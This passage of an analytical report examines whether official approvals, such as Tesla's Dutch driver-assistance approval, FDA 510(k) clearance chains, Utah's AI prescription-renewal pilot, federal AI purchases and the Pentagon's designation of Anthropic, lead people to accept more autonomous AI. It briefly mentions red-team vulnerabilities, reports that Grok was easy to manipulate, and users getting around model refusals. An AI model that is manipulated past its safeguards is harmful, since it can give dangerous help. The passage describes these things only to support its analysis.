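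Tesla has a strong interest in the next step regardless of public opinion. According to the Reuters report on the April approval, much of Tesla's trillion-dollar valuation depends on Elon Musk's bet that self-driving software and robotaxis will become a major source of revenue.

Officials have linked the approval to the future in fairly general terms. Italy's transport minister, Matteo Salvini, called his country's decision "another step forward toward innovation, technology and the mobility of the future," as quoted in Bhattacharjee's *Tesla Faces Crucial Dec. 15 EU Vote on Self-Driving Tech*. Salvini didn't claim that the approved system had shown driverless cars to be safe, though his words could suggest that such cars are coming. Traficom was more explicit. It noted that regulators are assessing Tesla's system alongside separate rules for fully self-driving cars, which may reach Finnish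 roads by 2028, and concluded that the approval had long-term significance and needed particular care.

A company that wants approval for an unsupervised car has to meet different requirements under separate rules, so it can't apply to have the driver removed from the existing certificate. The Dutch approval could still help such a company by making voters or ministers friendlier to those requirements, or by making the unsupervised car seem like a small change. None of the statements above shows this happening, though eight months is a short time for opinion to change in this way.

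In the United States, no agency approves driver assistance before sale. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and the regulator investigates afterward. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* reports that Tesla has relaxed its reminders to American drivers, and that Musk told shareholders the company would soon effectively allow them to text while the software drives, which is illegal in 49 states. In Europe, where the Dutch regulator RDW must approve every change, monitoring became stricter over the same period. Two markets can't prove much, but in this case supervision loosened in the one that didn't require official approval.

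### What drivers believe

Long before RDW's decision, many people thought cars could drive themselves. In a 2018 survey for Thatcham Research, a British research center, and Euro NCAP, Europe's crash-testing program, 71 percent of drivers in seven countries believed that they could already buy a self-driving car, though none was on sale.

In a survey published in 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, gave more than 2,000 drivers the names of five driver assistance systems without saying which company made them. Forty-eight percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot," Tesla's older system, compared with 33 percent or fewer for each of the other names. This supports the German ministry's complaint about "Full Self-Driving."

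Owners of such systems also overrate them. In a 2022 survey, the same institute asked about 600 regular users of three systems whether they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving.

| System | Comfortable treating the car as self-driving |
|---|---|
| Cadillac Super Cruise | 53% |
| Tesla Autopilot | 42% |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | 12% |

All three systems require a driver to watch the road. Super Cruise is designed for hands-free use on mapped highways and checks the driver's eyes with a camera, yet its users were the most likely to treat the car as self-driving. Permission to let go of the wheel may lead people to think the car can drive itself, even when a camera makes them keep watching. But each system's users had chosen their own cars, so the survey can't show how much of the difference came from the system and how much from its buyers' attitudes.

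The same worry applies to the hands-free system that RDW approved. American crash investigators have repeatedly found that drivers of partly automated cars pay less attention. Electrek cites research by the insurers' institute in which drivers were more than six times as likely to look at their phones after a month of using adaptive cruise control, a much simpler system. If Dutch drivers do the same, they will supervise Tesla's system less than RDW assumed.

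But American drivers overtrusted these systems without a regulator's approval, so overtrust among Dutch drivers wouldn't show that RDW's approval had caused it. A better test would use the different dates on which countries accept the Dutch approval, as researchers did with state marriage laws. It would compare how support for driverless cars changes in countries that have accepted the approval and in countries still waiting. People who don't own a Tesla would be the most informative, because they would have heard of the approval without any experience of the car.

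### Cruise's permits in California

Regulators can also quickly restrict driverless cars after approving them. On August 10, 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, and its rival Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Within days a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet in the city.

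On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On October 24, eleven weeks after Cruise got permission to charge for rides at any hour, the motor vehicle department suspended its driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented their safety.

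The commission's August vote was on a passenger service. The department was responsible for whether the cars could drive safely without anyone at the wheel, so people who took the vote as a verdict on safety were relying on the wrong agency. The department itself depended partly on what Cruise told it. It said Cruise did not at first show it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman, which Cruise disputed. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report about the crash to influence a federal investigation. RDW says it validated Tesla's data itself, which should make such a failure less likely, but outsiders can't check the validation while the test results remain unpublished.

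The suspension didn't make driverless cars in general unacceptable. Waymo kept its permits and later expanded, while General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. California's regulators distinguished between the two companies based on what each company's cars had done, even though the cars did much the same job on the same streets.

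## Approval of medical AI

Most AI medical devices reach the market through FDA clearance, which requires a device to be "substantially equivalent" to an older one. The older device is often another company's product, whereas California looked at each company's own cars.

This route is called 510(k), after a section of the federal law on food, drugs and devices. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* explains that the company has to show its device is at least as safe and effective as the older one, which the FDA calls the predicate. If the FDA agrees, it clears the device, which can then serve as the predicate for the next one. A company with no suitable predicate can ask for a De Novo review, in which the FDA assesses a new kind of device, and a device that passes can also become a predicate.

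Under 510(k), the law links one clearance to the next even if nobody's opinion changes. An FDA reviewer who privately doubts the predicate must still compare the new device with it.

Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, studied all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024. The FDA cleared 159 of them through 510(k) and authorized the other nine through De Novo review. The median review took 151 days for 510(k) and 372 days for De Novo, so companies have a strong reason to find a predicate, regardless of what anyone believes about that earlier device.

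The FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices. According to IntuitionLabs, a vendor that tracks the list, it had 1,614 entries after the September 4, 2026 update. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives the same total, up from 1,451 a year earlier. The title uses "approved" for all of them, although the FDA cleared most of them rather than approving them. The FDA warns that the list isn't comprehensive, because the agency finds devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms.

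### From broken bones to breast cancer

In the 2024 preprint *Beyond the Black Box*, Youssef, Fronk and colleagues traced the ancestry of 98 AI devices that help radiologists read images. One family began with OsteoDetect, a device that looks for broken bones, which the FDA authorized in 2018 after a De Novo review. Transpara, which looks for breast cancer on mammograms, was then cleared with OsteoDetect as its predicate (the earlier device to which a new one is compared), and eight later breast devices cited Transpara as theirs. Of the 17 devices the FDA had cleared for both detecting and diagnosing, only four looked for fractures. In another family, software that looks for coronary artery disease on ultrasound used a breast-lesion detector as its predicate.

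Youssef and colleagues think these clearances may well meet the FDA's definition of equivalence. Software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram does much the same job as software that marks them on a wrist X-ray, if the job is described that broadly. But a patient would probably describe the mammogram software's job as finding cancer.

They found no such mismatches among the other 73 devices, which either move urgent scans up the radiologist's list or only detect something. But this depends on what counts as a new task. *How Far Can a 510(k) Predicate Stretch?* (Shrestha, 2026) describes how one company used its software for flagging urgent head scans as the predicate for software that flags neck fractures, free gas in the abdomen and broken ribs. That is a lot of drift if the task is recognizing a particular condition, but none if the task is flagging urgent scans. Shrestha works for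 a consultancy that sells help with FDA clearance, so he has some interest in showing that a predicate can support very different devices, though he lists the devices behind his counts.

| Source | Devices counted | What had changed | How many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youssef and colleagues | 17 that detect and diagnose | No longer looks for fractures, as the first device did | 13 |
| Shrestha | 1,457 FDA records of AI devices | Predicate was for another part of the body | 85, which he puts at about 1 in 15 |
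| Shrestha | The same records | Predicate had another category of use | 60 |
| Almarie and colleagues | 141 predicates cited in 2024 | Predicate did not use AI | 50 |

These shares can't be averaged, because the first row compares a device with the start of the chain and the last three compare a device with its immediate predicate. A chain can drift a long way even if every step is short. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, which covers intensive care, describes substantial differences from the predicate for three devices, and 24 of the American devices it studied had come through 510(k). *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) found that the tasks of radiology devices often changed along the chain, but that only a few recalls might have involved the AI.

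Small losses can also add up. In an invented example, the first device in a chain finds 90 percent of tumors, and each successor finds one percentage point fewer than its predicate, a difference too small for its maker's tests to detect. The tenth successor finds 80 percent. Each clearance was reasonable on the evidence, but nobody compared the tenth successor with the first device.

Companies can also use the short steps deliberately. If a client's device is too different from any predicate, Shrestha advises considering two successive clearances, and gives the example of an ultrasound company that went from the bladder to the prostate to a nerve in the arm. This looks very much like a slippery slope, but it involves no change of attitude.

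The chain doesn't let a company skip testing, however. When software moved to a new part of the body in the cases Shrestha reviewed, the FDA repeatedly asked how well it performed there, though it didn't ask for evidence that patients fared better. He also found that a large jump in autonomy tends to force a company into De Novo review, because no cleared device has made the same claim. If so, the 510(k) route is more likely to create a slippery slope toward use on new organs than toward removing the doctor.

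The FDA, which knows best what a clearance involves, has refused to treat one clearance as vetting for a company's other products. On April 1, 2026, it denied a request from the AI company Harrison.ai to exempt certain radiology software from review under some conditions. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the FDA wrote that a clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" even in the processes behind the cleared device. The agency had reviewed several years of applications in one software category and found that it had put every one it eventually cleared on hold at some point, for reasons that included poor performance testing or results. Many of those applicants already had an earlier device on the market.

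### What a clearance tells doctors and patients

The holds suggest that the FDA catches weak applications, so clearance is worth something as evidence, but only about a narrow question. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) reports a search of trial registries and journals for every AI device on the FDA's list as of December 2025. The search linked only 34 of them to a registered prospective trial, and only three to a study of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. A doctor who takes clearance to mean that patients do better with the device is almost always assuming something no one has tested.

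Sellers also sometimes make claims that go beyond a device's clearance. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) compared the marketing of 119 devices with their clearance summaries. For 12.6 percent, the marketing claimed AI abilities that the clearance didn't cover, and another 6.7 percent were debatable. The federal rule against presenting clearance as official approval wouldn't necessarily apply to this, because a company can describe its clearance correctly and still exaggerate what the product does.

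Physicians' preference for "breakthrough" drugs suggests that clearance might make a doctor or patient readier to accept an AI tool, though counts of devices don't measure this effect. In the bacteria experiment, a certificate's influence shrank with experience of the AI, but radiologists often don't find out whether the software was right. The FDA made this point in its letter to reject the claim that they would easily notice errors. It noted that without a biopsy, a doctor can't be sure that a spot the software flags on a screening mammogram is a false alarm. So an inflated opinion of a cleared device could last for years in radiology, even among people who use it daily.

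### Software that renews prescriptions in Utah

Utah has taken a clearer step toward autonomy, outside the FDA's system. State law lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend enforcement of particular rules for a company that wants to test a use of AI. In January 2026 the state announced such an arrangement with Doctronic, a health technology company whose software renews prescriptions.

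The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, although its title calls it a draft. It runs for 12 months, and Doctronic can ask for one extension of up to 12 more months. The state's licensing division promises not to pursue the company for unlicensed practice when its software renews a prescription within the rules, but patients who are harmed can still sue.

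A patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software checks a national prescription database for a newer dose, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent laboratory tests. It either sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. The software may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. The roughly 190 permitted drugs include antidepressants and blood thinners as well as allergy tablets and vitamins.

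Doctors' checks become lighter in three phases:

| Phase | Who is covered | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterward |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a stricter version of phase 1, in which doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The signed text refers only to the first 250 patients.

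The same document therefore covers both supervised renewals (step A) and unsupervised ones (step B), so nobody has to persuade the public, or even the legislature, to accept step B once step A has gone well. The schedule lists what the company must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no required score. The office's director can also amend the plan in writing after consulting the licensing division. However, the office can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

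### What the results show so far

After about three months, Utah's Doctronic pilot was still in phase 1, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system had found possible vulnerabilities, which the office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office said it had no robust evidence yet of any benefit.

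TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that after five months, the software had recommended renewing the prescription in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctors had agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. For the other 9 percent, they wanted more information, such as a new laboratory result. The software passed the remaining 28 percent of cases to doctors, who thought it had been too cautious in 31 percent of them.

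Out of 1,000 requests, that is 720 recommended renewals, about 65 of which a doctor would have held back. In phase 3 those 65 would go straight to the pharmacy, and a monthly check of 5 to 10 percent would catch between three and seven of them, after the patients had their medicine. Most may be harmless, since Doctronic had rated its earlier disagreements with doctors as posing no more than a minor-to-moderate risk. But the doctors were judging from information that the software had collected, so they could easily have missed whatever it failed to ask about. The agreement rate is also well below the 99.2 percent that Doctronic reported in its application, which came from a study of 500 urgent-care cases co-written by its chief executive. That study tested a different task, which is a reason not to treat its figure as vetting for renewals.

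### Who objected, and what the state said it had done

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterward. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They asked the state to suspend the program, arguing that a prescription renewal is a clinical decision because a doctor has to look for side effects and check that the drug still works. The state replied the next day that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which considers whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing health records.

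The head of the American Medical Association also warned of serious risks to patients. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a rash or a headache, and somebody has to work out whether the drug caused it. Of the critics, Michelle Mello of Stanford came closest to Volokh's argument. TechTarget quotes her comparing the pilot to the camel's nose in the tent, and she warned of "scope creep," in which a company makes significant changes to a system that people have already accepted, with less scrutiny than it faced at the start. This could happen without anyone admiring the software more, if people simply stopped checking, as some of the workers in Hoeft and colleagues' experiment did.

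Utah tried to prevent people from reading too much into its decision. The agreement "does not constitute an endorsement or approval" by the state, and Doctronic needs written permission to mention it in advertising. Yet the office opens its own web page by announcing that it "has approved" the pilot and calls the renewals "safe, routine requests," though it adds further down that the state doesn't endorse any product. A law-firm note on the legal site JD Supra had the headline *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. Becker's began its report by describing renewals "without physician involvement," although a doctor had to authorize each one at the time. As with Tesla, some readers saw step B reported in the news before it had happened.

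In January the FDA declined to comment on the program. By July, the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) was reporting that state and federal laws technically don't let AI handle prescriptions, but that Utah had waived the requirements and the FDA had signaled that it didn't plan to intervene. Patients could take the FDA's inaction for a judgment that the software is safe.

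### Whether earlier approvals made the case

Doctronic's application rests mostly on shortages and cost. All but five of Utah's counties lack enough primary care doctors in at least part of the county, and the company cites estimates that patients who don't take their medicine cost American health care $100 billion to $300 billion a year. Margaret Busse, who runs the Utah Department of Commerce, said that automatic renewals could lower costs and free doctors for harder cases, and that the state wanted to help entrepreneurs who run into regulation.

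Earlier official decisions play a minor role in Doctronic's application. Doctronic noted that Utah had already let nurse practitioners, pharmacists, psychologists and physician assistants prescribe. An advocate could have argued that since the state no longer requires a doctor to prescribe, it needn't require a person, but Doctronic said only that those laws had not solved the problem. The office had also made two earlier agreements of this kind, for a teenage mental-health app and for software that helps diagnose dental conditions. In the application, Doctronic didn't cite either as a precedent or argue from the FDA's clearances of other AI.

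The documents fit cost and staffing pressure much better than they fit changed beliefs. Still, an application doesn't always state the real motives, and officials who had already made two such agreements may have found the third easier to sign. The earlier law that mattered most was probably the one that created the office, because it let a few officials waive the rules without a legislative vote on AI prescribing. Legal equivalence, helped by the shorter review, best explains the FDA's chains of devices.

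Doctronic hopes for further steps. Its application calls renewals an "ideal starting point" and suggests that its AI could later manage chronic conditions. The FDA may make that harder. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on requiring more of a generative AI device the more autonomous it is and the more its output matters to the patient, summarized in National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The discussion paper isn't policy, and it doesn't settle whether renewal software like Doctronic's counts as a device.

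The company was already talking to officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri in January, when the pilot had barely begun and other states had only Utah's approval to rely on. Officials there can now ask for the doctors' agreement rates, and whether they do would be a fair test of how persuasive Utah's approval is on its own.

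## Government purchase and use of AI as a signal

Utah's officials gave a company permission to use its software on patients. When a government buys AI for its own staff, it gives outsiders another reason to think well of the product, since they may assume officials wouldn't use software they distrust. In 2025 the United States government began buying AI on a large scale.

### What a federal buyer checks

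The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can use. On August 5, 2025, it added OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of products with contract terms already set. Agencies would otherwise normally spend months negotiating their own terms, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025). GSA officials said they had vetted the systems for performance and security but didn't disclose the contract terms, according to CDO Magazine's *US Adds OpenAI, Google, Anthropic to Approved Federal AI Vendor List* (2025). FedScoop reported that the officials also stressed the administration's policy against "ideological bias" in AI models.

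A program can pass all these checks and still be unsafe to use without supervision. Suppose a benefits office uses one to draft replies to claimants, and a clerk reads every draft. The security check should show that the program protects the claimants' data, but it can't show how many letters would be wrong if the clerk stopped reading them.

Federal rules leave it to the agency that uses AI software to decide how closely people will supervise it. Public Citizen's *Coalition Urges OMB to Block Federal Adoption of xAI's Grok* cites two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. Under them, an agency that buys AI must make sure its own use follows the government's risk rules. So when a newspaper reports a GSA agreement, the agencies may not yet have decided on supervision.

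The agreements also cover software with different degrees of autonomy. GSA (2025) announced that its August deal with Google included "agentic solutions", meaning software that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. An agency that starts with a chatbot can therefore move on to agentic software without negotiating a new agreement.

A low price makes a purchase even weaker evidence. Government Executive (2025) reported that agencies could get ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1 each. In September, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offered its Grok models for 42 cents per agency for 18 months. An office has little reason to turn down a product that costs a dollar or less, whatever its quality. GSA called Grok the "final frontier model" to join its suite. A purchasing agency that offers every leading model resembles the lenient regulator in the earlier example.

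### What the firms and agencies called it

Neither xAI nor GSA claimed that Grok could safely work without supervision. In the announcement by GSA (2025), Musk said that "xAI's frontier AI is now unlocked for every federal agency", and GSA described the offer as "secure access to advanced reasoning models". The same announcement mentions an "upgrade path" to subscriptions aligned with FedRAMP, the federal program that checks the security of cloud services, and with the Pentagon's security levels. Agencies that bought the 42-cent version were not yet getting those subscriptions.

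"Unlocked" suggests that an official had been keeping Grok out and had now let it in. This was partly true, since FedScoop mentions reported delays after controversies at the company. But GSA had only arranged a price and a contract.

Journalists used words that sound more like a regulator's decision. Bloomberg Government wrote in an August headline that the three companies were getting "approval", and its September headline was *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies*. Anyone who has heard that the FDA cleared a medical device could easily assume that GSA had done something similar.

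GSA's acting administrator, Michael Rigas, did want people to draw a conclusion from the government's use of AI, but it was about the country's standing. He called effective use of AI "critical to demonstrating we are the world's AI leader," a claim that doesn't depend on any particular model being safe.

### The dispute over Grok

In August 2025, before GSA's deal with xAI, more than 30 groups wrote to the director of OMB asking him to keep Grok out of federal agencies. They said Grok was ideologically biased and lacked safety testing, according to Axios (2025). Most of the groups objected to many of President Trump's policies, but they based their argument on his executive order against "woke AI", which requires the government to buy models that are accurate and neutral.

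They wrote again in October, after the deal. Public Citizen, the consumer group that organized the letters, argued that OMB's rules required GSA to at least publish its assessment of Grok. The groups also said that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had acknowledged in testimony that Grok's reported behavior contradicted the executive order.

They complained that GSA had bought Grok without showing that it met the government's own standards. Somebody worried about a slippery slope would add that the public might take the purchase as proof that Grok met them. Publishing the assessment would help with both concerns, because readers could see what GSA had and hadn't tested.

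According to *GSA Clears xAI's Grok 4 for Federal Use in 42-Cent OneGov Deal*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, GSA's AI safety team examined Grok 3 and Grok 4 and found Grok 4 suitable under the agency's guidelines. However, Public Citizen, which was campaigning against Grok, relayed a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report that GSA officials had warned that Grok was overly compliant and easy to manipulate, and that the Pentagon later approved it for classified use anyway. In March, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Pentagon for a copy of its agreement with xAI (Bloomberg Government's *xAI's Grok Poses Serious Risks to Military, Warren Tells Hegseth* (2026)).

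Within a few months, Grok went from being offered to civilian offices at a discount to work involving military secrets, which looks like a slippery slope. But if the Journal's report is right, the Pentagon wasn't relying on GSA's good opinion of the model, because the GSA officials who knew it were among those warning against it.

### From using Claude to using it for everything lawful

Before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, federal contractors had been using Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had won its first direct Pentagon contract in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Anthropic's terms for military customers ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. When the two sides negotiated over putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon asked for the right to use it for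 all lawful purposes, but Anthropic kept its two exceptions.

The Pentagon asked to go from supervised use of Claude to permission for any lawful use, including in weapons that choose their own targets. Its stated reason was that once it buys a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, without a private vendor dictating how. A general could hold that view about trucks, or about software he thought unreliable. Months of successful use may also have made officials more confident in Claude, but their argument didn't depend on that confidence.

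On February 27, 2026, the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal for classified systems (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic received the Pentagon's formal letters on March 4.

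Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in November that Anthropic wouldn't "do the things that we need them to do", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The danger he described was a supplier whose product might refuse an order. The label included no finding that Claude was dangerous when it acted alone. Someone who followed the news could reasonably conclude that Anthropic was more cautious than its competitors.

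### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that one designation was "illegal and baseless." According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, she found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had based its risk assessment on a misunderstanding of how the technology worked.

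On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but thought the law depended on what the company did, not why (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The Pentagon could therefore keep contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, though the ruling didn't bar Claude from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, and it was still pending on November 20.

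The government's conduct sent mixed messages too. The Pentagon used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, and the Commerce Department renegotiated an agreement to test Anthropic's unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In the experiment on legislatures and courts, each branch had less influence on people's moral judgments when the two disagreed, so the designation was probably a weaker signal than it would have been from a unanimous government.

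### What consumers did

Consumers, by contrast, made Claude the most popular free iPhone app in the United States over the weekend after Hegseth's announcement. Digiday's *How Anthropic's Pentagon refusal is paying off in downloads* collects figures from several market research firms, including Pulsar's score for how positively people talked about each company.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
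| US app downloads on March 1 | 185,510 | 312,210 |
| Change from the day before | +69% | +4% |
| Positivity score before OpenAI's Pentagon deal (out of 100) | 61.2 | 55.5 |
| Positivity score afterward | 63.9 | 49.3 |

Anthropic's score rose by only 2.7 points while OpenAI's fell by 6.2, so most of the widening gap came from people turning against the company the Pentagon had just chosen. ChatGPT's American uninstalls rose by 295 percent, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one-star reviews of the app in Apple's store grew by 775 percent. If government purchase generally made people trust an AI company, we would expect some sign of it here.

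OpenAI's critics and the people who downloaded Claude seem to have reacted to the public fight and to which side each company was on, rather than to the contract terms. The Pentagon had agreed to limits for OpenAI similar to those Anthropic wanted, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). In the same week, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training if it couldn't guarantee that more powerful models were safe, but this didn't stop the surge in Claude downloads.

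Some of Claude's rise was unrelated to the Pentagon. It ranked 131st in Apple's US free-app chart on January 30 and spent most of February in the top 20, before the designation. People who switch apps over a political dispute are also an unusual group. Pulsar's scores end on March 4, the day the formal letters arrived, so they measure the reaction to the dispute more than to the designation.

On February 25, two days before the announcement, Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 56 percent had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Among those aware of it, 50 percent thought that penalizing Anthropic was government overreach, and 35 percent thought it necessary for national security. Most Democrats (57 percent)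 called it overreach, while Republicans were closely split, with 44 percent calling it necessary and 39 percent overreach. Two weeks later, nearly half of the 1,541 registered voters in Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* sided with Anthropic over Hegseth.

These answers fit Volokh's conjecture that official decisions persuade people who trust the officials, but party loyalty explains them at least as well. Neither poll measured trust in Claude itself, so they can't show directly whether the label lowered it.

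### What corporate buyers did

Companies were more cautious. At a hearing in March, Anthropic's lawyer told Judge Lin that more than 100 business customers had expressed doubts about continuing to work with the company. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Sees Clients Step Back Following Government Ban*, he described three cases:

- a financial services firm halted talks over a $50 million contract;
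- a pharmaceutical company wanted to cut ten months from its contract;
- a financial technology company halved a $10 million contract and explicitly blamed the dispute.

Anthropic was trying to persuade a judge to act quickly, so its lawyer had a strong reason to present the worst cases. The customers may also have been protecting themselves without thinking any less of Claude. Hegseth had announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, which went further than the ban the appeals court later upheld. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that under the upheld ban, contractors may still have to find out where they use Claude in government work, report it and stop if told to. These requirements would apply even to a company that doubted the Pentagon's reasoning.

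Some buyers were also reacting to what they thought other people believed. Jon Chan of FTI Technology, which uses AI models in legal work, said his firm would switch to an OpenAI model if a client was "spooked" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Clash With Pentagon Puts Legal Tech Vendors on Edge*). A label can therefore reduce a product's sales through a perceived norm, even if neither the buyer nor the buyer's client has learned anything about how well the product works.

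Overall, businesses kept buying Claude. In April, 34.4 percent of the companies that use Ramp, an expense-management service, paid for Anthropic's products and 32.3 percent paid for OpenAI's, the first time Anthropic had led (Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026)). Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and attributes that quarter's slower growth mainly to stronger competing models.

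Sales might have grown even faster without the label. Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions, and in the prospectus for its share sale it warned investors of lost revenue and "negative perceptions" among customers. Such warnings are standard in a prospectus, and the company cited export restrictions on two of its models as well as the designation. The evidence suggests that official disapproval frightened some corporate buyers, especially those with government work, but did little to lower trust elsewhere.

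But this case is a poor test of approvals in general. People usually have to guess why officials approved something, but here the reasons were front-page news, many people disagreed with them, and the label had little to do with how well the product worked. Customers might have responded very differently if the Pentagon had dropped Claude after finding that it made dangerous mistakes.

### Whether government use makes people accept AI

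GSA says its agreements have expanded access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees (GSA). Most of the federal agreements date from between April 2025 and March 2026, when public opinion of AI worsened. In March 2026, 55 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) describes as an 11 percent increase since the previous April.

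If government use reassured people, the effect was too small to offset their worries. Seven in ten expected AI to cut jobs, for instance (Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Opinion might have soured even more without the federal purchase agreements, but we can't check this because there is no comparable country with the same worries and no such purchases. Most people probably never heard that federal office workers can now use ChatGPT.

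People may trust the military too little for its AI purchases to persuade many of them. When Morning Consult asked whom people trusted most on decisions about AI, 14 percent chose the military and 14 percent chose AI companies. The top choice was an independent scientific or ethics board, at 22 percent, and 25 percent weren't sure.

People also seem to separate military use of AI from AI that decides to kill. In a March survey of 1,000 Americans by the marketing agency TEAM LEWIS, most were open to more AI in national defense. In the Morning Consult survey, 79 percent wanted a human to always make the final decision before lethal force is used, and 21 percent supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons. The military was already using Claude by then, and had reportedly used it in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro (Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre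 Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*).

None of these surveys measures whether government use makes people more willing to accept AI that acts without review. Morning Consult could have tested this by adding one sentence before its question about AI-controlled weapons, telling half its respondents that the military already used Claude on classified systems. With 988 people in each half, it would probably have detected a change of five points or more from the 21 percent who supported deploying such weapons.

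## Testing by government AI institutes

An agency that buys AI software looks at its price, security and contract terms. A few governments also run institutes that examine the models themselves, often before release, which is closer to what most people would mean by vetting. The two most relevant here are the UK's AISI and the American center CAISSI, formerly CAISI.

### What the testers look for

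Both institutes mainly test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. A model that poses none of these serious dangers may still be unfit to work unsupervised. For example, a hospital that wants software to issue its own scan reports needs to know how many tumors the software misses, which a test of weapons chemistry doesn't measure.

The testers also often examine a version that customers never use. According to NIST's May 5, 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards." When safeguards make a model refuse a dangerous request, testers can't tell whether it could have answered. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions about making a nerve agent, the public version answers three and refuses the rest,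 but with the safeguards off it answers 70 correctly. A spy who stole the model, or a clever user who got around the refusals, could get those 70 answers.

A low score with the safeguards off is therefore more conclusive than a high one. If the model can answer only three questions without safeguards, the public version is unlikely to do better, unless the testers asked in the wrong way. A score of 70 does not show whether the public is in danger, because that depends on how well the safeguards work.

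### Agreements without a pass mark

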